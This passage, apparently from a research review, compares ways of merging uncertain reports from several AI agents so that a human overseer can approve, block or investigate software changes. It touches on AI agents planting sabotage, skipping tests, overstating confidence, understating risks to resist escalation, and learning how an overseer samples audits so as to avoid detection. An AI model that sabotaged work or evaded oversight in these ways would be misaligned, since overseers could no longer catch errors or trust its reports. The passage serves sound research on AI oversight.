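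The comparison version kept the same documents and a similar way of choosing questions, but the model extracted ordinary probabilities from the passages in place of masses. Success here means that the system reached the right answer:

| Model and subject | With probabilities | With masses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, law | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, medicine | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, law | 57.9% | 64.3% |
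| Qwen3 32B, medicine | 64.2% | 68.1% |

The version with masses also asked slightly fewer questions each time. The gains are larger in law, but 5.2 points there is only 11 of 211 cases, while the medical test had 1,273 cases.

This is good evidence that letting a model leave some mass uncommitted can help when passages are vague. It doesn't show that Yager's rule is the best way to merge the passages, because the comparison changed both the masses and the rule. It also doesn't show much about merging agents, since a single model read every passage. Another language model played the user.

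The masses also do not protect the system from a bad source. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with a reference text that the model wrote itself, success with GPT-5 nano fell from 66.5% to 64.1% in law but rose from 69.3% to 74.6% in medicine. In medicine, the source therefore mattered more than whether the system used masses or probabilities.

In a smaller test that keeps the inputs fixed, *EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far to trust each position in a list of recommendations. It merges three signals from a single run of a model, including how sharply the model focuses on parts of its input, and measures success by the correlation between confidence and the quality of the ranking. The best signal alone reached 0.151, all three merged by Dempster's rule reached 0.153, and a version that gave less weight to uncertain signals reached 0.158. Such small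 gains are unsurprising because all three signals come from the same run.

### Where does the mass on ignorance come from?

JailJudge fixes the mass on ignorance in advance, and *INFOGATHERER* relies on a model's reading of each passage. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate it from what the model does when someone asks it the same question several times:

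1. The model gives five short answers, and the system records the probability the model assigned to each.
2. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. The mass on each group is the total probability of the different answers in it.
4. The probability of every answer that did not come up goes on the whole frame.

In their example, the question is whose coronation a march by William Walton was written for. The model's answers include "queen elizabeth", which could mean Elizabeth II or another queen of that name. The system therefore puts its mass on a set. The table shows two cases with the same answers but different probabilities:

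| Answer | Mass, first case | Mass, second case | Rescaled, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| A Queen Elizabeth | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Ignorance | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

An older method, semantic entropy, rescales the probabilities of the observed answers so that they sum to 1. This makes the two cases look identical, although the five answers in the second case cover only 40% of what the model might have answered. The new method distinguishes them, giving an uncertainty score of 1.83 in the first case and 2.20 in the second.

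Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested whether a high uncertainty score predicts a wrong answer. Across 40 combinations of model and dataset, their method beat each of seven alternatives significantly more often than it lost. The margins were small. With Llama-2-7b on a trivia test, a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one 83.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for semantic entropy. On two of the four datasets, that model's leftover probability alone predicted wrong answers slightly better than the full method did.

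This leftover probability measures how much of the model's possible output the sample missed, not how much the model knows. In one of their examples, a model was asked who created Sergeant Cuff. Its sampled answers all meant Charles Dickens, but the right answer is Wilkie Collins. The system put about 0.80 on Dickens and 0.20 on ignorance. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer therefore leaves little mass on ignorance.

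The method would be hard to apply to software reviews. Any particular long answer has a very low probability, so a full written review would leave nearly all the mass on ignorance. If the agent had to choose between "safe", "faulty" and "malicious", a few samples could cover every option and leave no ignorance, even if the agent had never opened the code. The method also needs the model's probability for each word, which many commercial models do not provide. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested it only on older models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon.

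### Why a stated confidence is not enough

The simplest alternative is to ask the agent how confident it is. But an answer of 60% for "safe" doesn't show how much of the other 40% is ignorance rather than belief in "unsafe".

The 60% may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that language models often state high confidence in incorrect reasoning, even after researchers try to correct this. *INFOGATHERER* attributes the problem partly to training that rewards confident answers, even to incomplete questions, over expressing uncertainty.

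Merging reports can turn guesses into a confident conclusion. Suppose three agents know nothing about a software change, but each guesses that it is harmful and gives it a score of 8. JailJudge's formula and Dempster's rule turn these guesses into a belief of 0.96 that the change is harmful. No combination rule can account for the agents' ignorance if they don't report it.

For an overseer, a useful test of these systems is whether ignorance would rise if an agent had skipped its checks:

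| System | What sets the mass on ignorance | Would it rise if an agent skipped its checks? |
|---|---|---|
| JailJudge | A fixed value of 0.1 | No |
| DEAR | How little the responses resemble one another | Only if the agent's response became less like the others |
| *INFOGATHERER* | A model's reading of how vague a text is | Only if the text showed it |
| Evidential Semantic Entropy | The probability of answers that did not come up | Only if the agent's possible answers became more varied |

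### Scoring claims by where they came from

The system described in *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) may offer a better starting point. It checks reports from agents that investigate faults in computer systems. One agent might examine a database and another the network, and a further agent combines their findings. Kamelhar decided against using the full theory of belief functions.

A judge sorts the claims in the combined report into four groups. Grounded claims have support in the evidence, ungrounded claims lack it, and contradicted claims conflict with it. Complementary claims add a different explanation that conflicts with nothing. Each claim also has a weight that depends on its source. The output of a tool counts close to 1, while a model's own inference counts for less. If G, U, X and K are the total weights of the four groups in that order, and ρ is a penalty between 0 and 1, the score is:

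S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρ × X + K)

The report goes ahead if the score is 0.80 or above. If the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, an agent rewrites the summary, and if it is below 0.65, the agents investigate again. For example, grounded claims with a total weight of 3 and ungrounded claims with a weight of 1 give a score of 0.75, so an agent would rewrite the summary.

Kamelhar calls the score a simplification of Dempster-Shafer theory and gives two reasons for not using the whole theory: tool outputs from one investigation are not independent sources, and combining the masses for every claim would take too much computation. The lack of independence is a good reason to avoid Dempster's rule but a weaker reason to avoid belief functions altogether, because the cautious rule and averaging were designed for shared evidence. Computation would not be a problem in the software example, where a frame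 of three answers has only seven non-empty sets.

The simplification also makes a score of 0.5 ambiguous, like the 50% discussed earlier. A report gets this score if its grounded and ungrounded claims have equal weight or, by convention, if it makes no claims. However, the judge can separately decline to score a report.

Kamelhar tested the score on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. Giving every type of evidence the same weight made no detectable difference over 50 claims, perhaps because such short claims involve few types of evidence. Removing the penalty for contradictions raised the average score by 0.058 over 1,000 claims, but under the formula, removing it can never lower a score. Neither result shows that the weights lead to better decisions.

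Even so, an overseer's software can check the source of a claim in a log. None of these studies used such checks to assign mass, but a system could put mass on "safe" only when a test covered the changed code and passed, and leave it on ignorance when the agent merely inferred that the change was safe. If an agent skipped its tests, its report would then carry more ignorance, whatever confidence the agent stated.

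### The missing comparison

To find out how much belief functions contribute, researchers would need to merge the same reports in several ways and know in advance what the agents share. An experiment on software reviews could work like this:

1. Collect changes with known answers, including some with planted faults and some with planted sabotage.
2. Vary the evidence. For some changes, all the agents read the same test log, and for others each agent gets the results of different tests.
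3. Vary the models separately. Some teams consist of copies of one model and others of different models with similar accuracy.
4. Save every report, both as masses and as ordinary probabilities.
5. Merge the saved reports with a majority vote, an average, Bayes' theorem, Dempster's rule, the cautious rule and Yager's rule. Include the best single agent as a baseline.
6. Choose the cut-off for each method on a separate set of changes, so that no method gains from a cut-off that happens to suit it.

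The experiment should vary the evidence and the models separately, because two copies of a model can make the same mistake even when they read different documents. Besides accuracy, it should measure how often further checks change the verdict. If the mass on ignorance means what the theory intends, the verdict should change more often when that mass is high than when it is low.

Small studies would not settle the question. If two rules gave different verdicts on 10% of changes, and one rule were 2 percentage points more accurate overall, researchers would need about 2,000 changes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

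Anyone who has the three scores that JailJudge's judges gave each answer could average them and compare the resulting verdicts with those from Dempster's rule, without running any model again. This comparison would not show the effect of dependence between judges, because all three were copies of GPT-4 with the same instructions.

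## Would merging sets of probabilities work better?

Instead of masses, an overseer could ask each agent for a range of probabilities. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. For a yes-or-no question, it is usually a range. Credal sets can express some kinds of knowledge that belief functions cannot, and they suit a group looking for common ground. They are less useful for adding up independent evidence, because merging two identical ranges leaves the range unchanged.

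Suppose one agent puts the probability that a software change is harmful at 0.1 to 0.3, and another puts it at 0.6 to 0.8. Here are three ways to merge the ranges:

| Method | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only what both agents allow (intersection) | Empty | Both ranges are right |
| Take the smallest range that covers both | 0.1 to 0.8 | At least one range is right |
| Average the lower ends and the upper ends | 0.35 to 0.55 | Each range has an even chance of being the right one |

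The empty intersection shows that at least one agent is wrong, but not which one. The covering range is safe but wide, and it includes the gap between 0.3 and 0.6 that both agents ruled out. The average lies entirely inside that gap, so it contradicts both reports, though it may be a reasonable probability for an overseer who has no idea which agent to believe.

Destercke and Antoine note that when sources conflict strongly, intersections are often empty and unions are often too imprecise to be useful. An alternative they describe, attractive in theory, is to find the largest groups of mutually consistent sources, intersect the ranges within each group, and keep all the results. If a third agent reported 0.2 to 0.4, the overseer would get "0.2 to 0.3, or 0.6 to 0.8", which keeps the disagreement visible.

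### Bounds on a probability, or weight of evidence?

Every belief function defines a credal set, which contains all the distributions that fit between belief and plausibility, but some credal sets do not match any belief function. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives the example of three exclusive answers, each with a probability of at most one half. To match these bounds, a belief function would need a plausibility of 0.5 for each answer, and so a belief of 0.5 in each pair of answers. Each single answer would need a mass of zero, because its probability might be zero. Each of the three pairs would then need a mass of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, but masses must add up to 1. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, also finds belief functions too narrow for some common kinds of uncertainty, but warns that sets of probabilities may not be informative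 enough for some purposes.

Dempster's rule does not operate on these sets and can give answers they exclude. The first range above corresponds to masses of 0.1 on "harmful" and 0.7 on "not harmful", and the second to masses of 0.6 and 0.2, with 0.2 on ignorance in each report. The rule merges them into a range of 0.36 to 0.43, which is outside both agents' ranges. This also happens when agents agree, as two copies of the earlier 0.72 report, whose range for "harmful" is 0.72 to 0.82, merge into 0.89 to 0.91.

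Fagin and Halpern explain the difference in *A new approach to updating beliefs* (2013, written in 1990) by separating two meanings of belief. If belief is a lower bound on a probability, a second agent that knows the same bounds adds nothing. If belief measures the weight of evidence, two agents with independent evidence of harm make a stronger case than one. Fagin and Halpern consider Dempster's rule appropriate only for the second meaning. Shafer agrees that belief functions are not bounds, and says he chose their name to prevent that reading.

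*Combination of Evidence Using the Principle of Minimum Information Gain* objects that the joint probabilities behind Dempster's rule may be inconsistent with the individual ones. In the earlier murder story, for example, the chance that the witness was sober falls from 0.8 to 0.62 after the police find the blond hair. This is a fault only if the 0.8 was supposed to stay fixed. If belief measures evidence, the drop makes sense because the hair is a reason to doubt the witness.

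### Pearl's objections to belief functions

Pearl argues that belief functions also go wrong when someone learns a new fact. The best-known example is a puzzle about three prisoners, which can be restated with software changes. One of three changes contains sabotage, and each is equally likely to be the sabotaged one. An agent knows which it is but won't reveal anything directly about change 1. It agrees to name a safe change from the other two, and names change 2.

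If change 3 is the sabotaged one, the agent had to name change 2. If change 1 is, the agent could choose, and α is the probability that it names change 2 in that case. The probability that change 1 is sabotaged is then:

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (1 + α)

An agent that chooses at random has α = 1/2, which leaves the probability at 1/3. If the overseer doesn't know α, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Fagin and Halpern derive a formula that gives this range directly from belief and plausibility. For any claim X and new fact E:

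Bel(X given E) = Bel(X and E) / [Bel(X and E) + Pl(not X, and E)]

Pl(X given E) = Pl(X and E) / [Pl(X and E) + Bel(not X, and E)]

Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 rather than a range. Fagin and Halpern show that this is correct if the agent names change 2 whenever it can. But if the agent had named change 3, the rule would also have given 1/2, which is correct only if the agent names change 3 whenever it can, and no agent could follow both policies.

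Shafer replies that the puzzle breaks the rule's conditions, because the agent always chooses a fact that leaves change 1 under suspicion. The overseer would make the same mistake with ordinary probability by conditioning only on "change 2 is safe" and ignoring how the agent came to mention it. The reply is sound, but it requires the overseer to know how an AI agent decides which findings to mention, and overseers seldom do.

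Pearl also objects to how belief functions handle general rules. Suppose a change is safe with certainty 0.9 if the tests cover it and 0.7 if they don't. Someone who doesn't know whether the tests cover it should still believe "safe" to at least 0.7. The usual way of writing such rules as masses gives a belief of only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. In one of Pearl's examples, dividing one of two cases into four lowers the belief from 0.63 to 0.06. Pearl concludes that belief functions suit a specific piece of evidence better than knowledge of what generally happens.

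Pearl also questions whether anyone needs the full set of masses. If the overseer has starting probabilities, only each agent's plausibility for each single answer affects the result. For the two software reviews, the products of these plausibilities are 0.3 for safe, 0.4 for faulty and 0.1 for malicious. If 90% of changes are safe, 9% faulty and 1% malicious, multiplying these rates by the products and rescaling gives 88%, 12% and 0.3%. Dempster's rule gives the same result. Shafer replies that belief functions are for cases in which nobody can construct convincing probabilities. An overseer with a reliable base rate therefore needs them less.

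### When new evidence widens the range

In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and nobody else knows which. Peter will toss a fair coin and guess "ham" on heads and "turkey" on tails. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. The table compares Paul's chance of winning under the two methods. The set contains a distribution for every probability of ham from 0 to 1, and in each one the coin is independent of the sandwich.

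| What Paul has learned | Set of probabilities | Belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | exactly 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Which sandwich it is | exactly 1/2 | exactly 1/2 |
| How the coin landed | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With belief functions, Paul's belief that he will win starts at 0, because neither result of the toss proves a win. Learning that Mary made a ham sandwich raises his belief to 1/2, and so does learning that she made a turkey sandwich. Pearl calls this the "spoiled sandwich" effect. If Paul's belief will be 1/2 whichever answer he gets, it should already be at least 1/2. Someone who acted on such beliefs would pay for information that could not matter.

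Shafer's reply that sets of probabilities break the same principle is only partly true. Fagin and Halpern show that if the lower bound would be at least 1/2 after either answer, it must be at least 1/2 beforehand, so sets avoid the fault in the example. But Pearl also wants the first value to lie between the two later ones, and sets can violate that. If Paul sees the coin land heads, he wins only if the sandwich is ham, so the range for his probability of winning widens from exactly 1/2 to everything between 0 and 1. The range widens just as much if he sees tails.

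This widening is called *dilation*, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines as the new range containing the old one whatever the evidence turns out to be. The three software changes are another example, since the probability for change 1 goes from exactly 1/3 to a range of 0 to 1/2 whichever change the agent names.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that in such cases the first range seems too precise, the second too imprecise, or both. In the sandwich story, though, both ranges describe Paul's evidence correctly. His 1/2 depended entirely on the coin being fair. Once he has seen the coin, his chance depends on the sandwich, which he knows nothing about.

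Dilation is still a practical problem. Paul would take a bet at slightly better than even odds before the toss but might refuse it afterwards, even though he knew he would feel this way however the coin landed. He might even pay not to look. When an overseer's range widens after a report, the report's meaning usually depends on something unknown, such as how the agent chose what to mention. Finding that out is better than collecting more reports of the same kind.

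*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to explore updating methods that can narrow the range instead. But a range that narrows no matter what the evidence shows is no better. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* compares this narrowing to creating knowledge "out of thin air", and it happens with belief functions when Paul learns about the sandwich.

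Sets have a more serious problem when the overseer starts from complete ignorance. Suppose the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 1, and a test gives a result that is 100 times as likely if the change is harmful as if it is harmless. After the test, the range is still 0 to 1, because a starting probability close enough to zero stays close to zero. An overseer who starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.99 ends with 0.50 to 0.9999. Belief functions don't have this problem, because merging a report with total ignorance leaves the report unchanged.

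### Which conditions can a merging rule meet?

Stewart and Ojea Quintana make the strongest case for sets of probabilities in *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities*. Although each agent gives a single probability for every answer, their rule produces a set containing all the agents' distributions and every weighted average of them. They compare this rule with the usual ways of merging opinions into one distribution, none of which meets all the conditions researchers have proposed.

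For example, suppose two agents put the probability of harm at 0.2 and 0.8, and both then see a test result that is four times as likely if the change is harmful. Averaging first and then updating gives 0.80, but updating first and then averaging gives 0.72. A geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities, takes the square root and rescales so the results sum to 1, gives 0.80 in either order. Merging the probabilities into a set also gives the same result in either order, a range from 0.50 to 0.94.

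The geometric mean has a different fault, which is that it can change a probability the agents agree on. Suppose two agents both put "safe" at 0.5, but one splits the rest into 0.4 for "faulty" and 0.1 for "malicious", while the other does the reverse. The geometric mean raises "safe" to 0.56. An average or a set leaves it at 0.5.

Dempster's rule combines ordinary probabilities by multiplying them and rescaling, which turns two opinions of 0.8 into 0.94. In the next table, "no" means a rule breaks the condition in at least some cases.

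| Condition | Average | Geometric mean | Product | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical opinions stay unchanged | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The result for an answer depends only on the agents' probabilities for it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Merging before or after shared evidence makes no difference | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fact that every agent considers irrelevant stays irrelevant | No | No | No | Yes |
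| One agent's private evidence counts as if the whole group had it | No | No | Yes | No |

An average meets the first four conditions only if it gives one agent all the weight. In 1982, Walley used impossibility results like this to argue for sets of probabilities. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Learning and pooling, pooling and learning* extends the result about the order of merging and updating to some other kinds of updating.

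The fourth condition matters when agents assess several parts of a system. Suppose two agents agree that a fault in one module tells them nothing about a fault in another. One agent puts the probability of each fault at 0.1, and the other agent puts it at 0.9. After averaging, finding the first fault raises the probability of the second from 0.50 to 0.82. With the set instead of a single average, the range for the second fault stays at 0.1 to 0.9. Some of the averages in the set still link the two faults, which is one reason critics would keep only the agents' own distributions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that this smaller set also meets the first four conditions.

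Not everyone accepts the conditions. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), Kyburg and Pittarelli imagine a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers about extraterrestrials may show which professor to ignore about where Nixon lives. A rule that meets the second condition cannot use this information. An overseer would likewise want to discount an agent's verdict on safety if the same report contained an obviously absurd claim.

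Sets fail the last condition in the table, so if only one agent runs a decisive test, the merged set moves less than it would if everyone had seen the result. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this desirable, since evidence that only one member has is not common ground. They also accept that merging never reduces uncertainty, and think a group should reduce it by gathering evidence together.

That defence works for a committee that wants a fair starting point, but an overseer usually wants to learn from what each agent found. Stewart and Ojea Quintana recognise that this is a different task, in which the decision maker should treat the opinions as evidence and ask how likely each report would be under each possible answer. If ten agents independently find evidence of harm and each reports 0.7 to 0.9, the covering range is still 0.7 to 0.9, so the nine extra investigations add no support,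 just as under the cautious rule.

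## How does merged evidence lead a person to approve, block or investigate?

Besides belief and plausibility, the overseer needs to assign a loss to each kind of mistake, because a small chance of sabotage can matter more than a large chance of a minor fault. The overseer can then use the merged masses to calculate a range of expected losses for each action, and rule out any action whose expected loss is certain to be higher than another's. If more than one action remains, the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

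### Expected loss as a range

Suppose the losses for the software change, in any convenient unit, are:

| Action | If safe | If faulty | If malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Block | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Investigate | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Blocking a safe change wastes good work, and blocking a faulty one still means someone has to fix it. Investigating takes the same effort whether the change is safe or faulty.

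Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the ways of turning masses into a choice. Most of them start by finding an action's smallest and largest loss within each set of answers. Here is the calculation for approving the change, with the masses that Dempster's rule gave for the two reviewers:

| Set of answers | Mass | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| {S} | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
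| {F} | 0.41 | 20 | 20 |
| {S, F} | 0.10 | 0 | 20 |
| {F, M} | 0.07 | 20 | 100 |
| Whole frame | 0.10 | 0 | 100 |

Multiplying each loss by its mass and adding gives an expected loss of between 9.7 and 27.6 (using unrounded masses). With these losses there is a shortcut that needs only belief and plausibility:

largest expected loss of approving = 20 × Pl(something is wrong) + 80 × Pl(malicious)

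Replacing plausibility with belief gives the smallest expected loss.

The overseer can then apply one of three decision rules:

- *Lowest pignistic loss.* Split each mass equally among the answers in its set. This gives a single probability for each answer, which Smets called the pignistic probability, and so a single expected loss for each action.
- *Least worst-case loss.* Compare only the upper ends of the ranges.
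- *Rejecting beaten actions.* Drop an action if another one has a lower expected loss however the masses on sets are divided among their answers. More than one action may survive.

| Action | Dempster's rule: range | Dempster's rule: pignistic | Yager's rule: range | Yager's rule: pignistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 9.7 to 27.6 | 17.6 | 5.6 to 58.0 | 27.0 |
| Block | 4.1 to 6.1 | 5.0 | 2.4 to 7.8 | 4.6 |
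| Investigate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under Dempster's rule, investigating is the best choice by every criterion, because even the smallest expected loss of blocking is above 4, the loss from investigating. Under Yager's rule, which moves the conflict to ignorance, investigating still beats approving, but the expected loss of blocking ranges from below 4 to above it, so neither blocking nor investigating can be ruled out. The first two decision rules still favor investigating, but only with an added assumption about how the ignorance would be resolved.

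### What each decision rule assumes

Smets had two reasons for turning masses into probabilities before acting. First, someone who bets according to anything else can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Second, the conversion should respect mixtures. If the overseer is unsure which of two mass functions applies, mixing them before or after the conversion should give the same result. Only equal splitting meets this second condition.

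But the result of equal splitting depends on how finely the frame divides the answers. Suppose the overseer replaces "malicious" with three kinds of malice, such as stealing data, opening a back door and destroying files, and gives each the same losses "malicious" had. Under Yager's rule, the pignistic probability of "safe" then falls from 0.37 to 0.31 even though the evidence is the same, because the 0.48 on the whole frame is split among five answers instead of three. The expected loss of blocking drops from 4.6 to 3.8, and the pignistic choice switches from investigating to blocking.

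Denœux illustrates the same fault with an investor who has no idea which of three economic scenarios will occur, and so averages each stock's payoffs across them. If the investor splits one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, a different stock comes out best. Smets answered that the user must fix a "betting frame" before the conversion, but Denœux finds that there isn't always a clear basis for choosing one. The ranges in the table don't have this problem, because splitting an answer into several with the same losses leaves the smallest and largest loss in each set unchanged.

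Minimising the worst case avoids this dependence but can be very cautious. A compromise is to take a weighted average of the two ends of the range. The weight on the bad end is called a "pessimism index", which one of its proponents interprets as the decision maker's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. Under Yager's rule, an overseer whose index is below 0.30 would block the change, and one with a higher index would investigate. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz argued for using only the two ends by showing that, for someone who is completely ignorant, a few plausible conditions on choice imply that only an action's best and worst consequences matter.

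Denœux also covers *minimax regret*, which compares each action with the one that would have been best in hindsight. It too favours investigating here, under both Dempster's and Yager's rules. Its weakness is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. In the investment example, adding a stock that the investor doesn't choose changes which of the original stocks ranks first.

An overseer who wants to know what the evidence alone supports should first reject beaten actions, since this adds no assumption about the undivided mass. If several actions remain, the overseer has to choose between them on other grounds, but will know that the evidence didn't settle the choice.

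### How firm is the answer?

The decision not to approve holds under all seven combination rules applied to these reports earlier. The smallest expected loss from approving is at least 20 times the belief that something is wrong, so investigating is better than approving whenever that belief is above 0.2. Under every rule, it was at least 0.28.

The choice between blocking and investigating is much closer. Under Dempster's rule, investigating is better by only 0.14. If investigating cost 4.5 instead of 4, neither action could be ruled out. The same would happen if the overseer lowered trust in agent 1 to 0.8, because the range for blocking would become 3.2 to 5.6. Few overseers could estimate that cost or their trust in an agent precisely enough to rely on such a margin.

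The fixed loss of 4 for investigating is also only right if the investigation finds the truth. Suppose it sometimes misses sabotage, and the overseer then approves the change and incurs a further loss of 100. With the pignistic probabilities from Dempster's rule, blocking is better than investigating if the investigation misses more than 15% of sabotage. The investigation therefore has to use different evidence rather than have another agent read the same test log.

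### When should a case go to a person?

When agents submit many changes, software can approve or block some of them and pass the rest to the overseer. Three obvious reasons to escalate a case are high conflict between the reports, a wide gap between belief and plausibility, and high stakes. The first two can mislead when the system looks at them alone, as these cases show:

| Reports | K | Widest gap | Actions that survive |
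|---|---|---|---|
| One agent puts 0.9 on {F}, another puts 0.9 on {M}, each with the rest on {F, M} | 0.81 | 0.05 | Block |
| One agent puts everything on {F, M} | 0 | 1 | Block |
| Two independent agents each put 0.75 on {S}, with the rest on the whole frame | 0 | 0.06 | Approve or investigate |

In the first case, the agents disagree strongly about intent, but both rule out that the change is safe. In the second, "faulty" and "malicious" each have an interval from 0 to 1, but the expected loss of blocking is at most 2 either way. A person might want to know who planted the fault, but doesn't need to know that to decide whether to release the change. In the third case, the reports agree and the gap is small, but the expected loss of approving still ranges from 0 to 6.3 because the remaining ignorance of 0.06 includes the possibility of a loss of 100.

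A better trigger takes into account both the gap and the stakes. It escalates a change when more than one action remains, or when the only remaining action is to investigate. The software then approves a change only if the largest expected loss from approving it is below the expected loss from investigating. With the losses above, the plausibility of malice must be below 0.04. A single agent that leaves 0.2 on ignorance can never meet that threshold, however it assigns the rest of its belief.

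The system needs to check conflict separately, because Dempster's rule removes it before any losses are calculated. It can do this by repeating the calculation with Dubois and Prade's rule, which moves each contradictory product to the answers in dispute. In the first case in the table, the loss from blocking is then between 0.2 and 1.8, so the conflict doesn't affect the decision. For the two software reviewers, the loss from blocking is between 3.0 and 7.8, so the conflict does affect the decision. Yager's rule is less suitable for this check. In the first case, it would give a range of 0.2 to 8.3, because it moves the conflict to a set that includes "safe", which both agents had excluded.

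### Why unanimity is a poor reason to skip review

The easiest way to save an overseer's time is to skip review whenever all the agents agree. This is reasonable only if the agents are independent. Suppose three agents each put 0.8 on "safe" and 0.2 on ignorance:

| Assumption about the three reports | Remaining ignorance | Largest expected loss of approving |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (Dempster's rule) | 0.008 | 0.8 |
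| Possibly the same evidence (cautious rule) | 0.2 | 20 |

Under the first assumption, the system would approve the change without further review, but under the second, the overseer has learned no more from three reports than from one. The overseer can't tell from the agreement alone which assumption is right.

The decision also depends on how serious the reviewers' errors are, which an overall error rate doesn't show. Kohli's nine AI judges were wrong on about 9% of the questions where they were unanimous. If unanimous software reviewers had the same error rate and all their errors were ordinary faults, approving without review would cost 1.8 on average, less than an investigation. If all their errors were sabotage, it would cost 9.1.

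An overseer can estimate the risk by checking a random sample of the changes that every agent approved. If we ignore ordinary faults, approving without review is worthwhile when fewer than 4% of these changes are malicious. To be 95% confident of that, the overseer would have to check 74 of them and find no sabotage. The checks must be able to detect sabotage, and agents that learn how the overseer draws the sample could avoid being caught. Sampling is still better than exempting unanimous verdicts, because without checks nobody would discover an error that all the agents share.

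### Confident agents that ask for help

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system of the same name in which one agent's request is enough to trigger escalation, whereas many systems escalate when an agent's confidence is low. The system assigns AI agents with roles such as nurse, physician or specialist to three tiers, with up to three agents in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence in that level, its reasons, and whether the case should go higher. The next tier can refuse the escalation. The second tier accepted 85.0% of cases from the first, and the third accepted 70.1% of cases from the second.

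When the system requested human review of a case, the last agent's median confidence was higher than when it did not. Most agents with confidence above about 0.90 had rated the risk as high or critical. The agents rate their confidence in the *risk level*, so an agent that is sure a case is dangerous has a good reason to call a doctor, though Kim and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. A rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have missed many of these dangerous cases. In terms of belief functions, high belief in "malicious" and high plausibility of "malicious" are both reasons to escalate, but only high plausibility can come from ignorance.

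Removing the first tier lowered safety scores more than removing either of the others. Kim and colleagues think this is because the first tier filters cases first and handles a large share of them. Using the strongest models only in the first tier worked nearly as well as using them in every tier. The researchers also added agents instructed to understate risks and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as the share of these agents grew, but stayed above those of two rival systems.

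Six doctors also worked through 20 cases about which patients to treat first. The system chose the right answer in 8 cases (40%) alone and in 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The feedback didn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones, but four corrections in 20 cases could be due to chance.

An overseer who wants to tune escalation on past cases also needs to know which escalations were justified, and even experts may disagree about that. When the doctors rated whether a case had needed human review, the reliability of their average rating was 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It was −0.10, meaning no agreement at all, when they rated whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks.

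### Do people use disagreement between advisers?

Even a well-chosen escalation helps only if the person uses the reports well. Research suggests that people treat conflict and vagueness differently. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people tend to prefer vague sources that agree over precise sources that contradict each other, and that they trust conflicting sources less.

In a 2011 study by Laure Cabantous and three colleagues, insurers in the United States charged more when experts' estimates of a risk were vague or conflicting than when the probability was clear. They charged more for conflict than for vagueness when the risk was a flood or hurricane, but less when it was a fire. People therefore treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, which is a reason to show them separately, but the direction of the difference depends on the case.

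Lu, Wang and Yin reported in 2024 that people who always saw a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, they sometimes relied less on the AI when it was wrong without also relying less on it when it was right.

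Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a larger experiment with several AI advisers at once. They recruited 348 participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants gave a first answer, saw the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while the participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

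With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

How far the advisers agreed had a larger effect. The next table covers cases with three advisers in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

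| Task | Participant wrong, advisers right: switched (3–0) | Switched (2–1) | Participant right, advisers wrong: kept answer (3–0) | Kept answer (2–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity among advisers made people more willing to accept good advice and much less able to resist bad advice. When judging incomes, only 21% of participants who were right kept their answer after three advisers gave a wrong one. When one adviser dissented, 60% kept it, but the share of participants who accepted a correction halved. Overall, when participants and advisers disagreed, final answers were right only 47% to 57% of the time.

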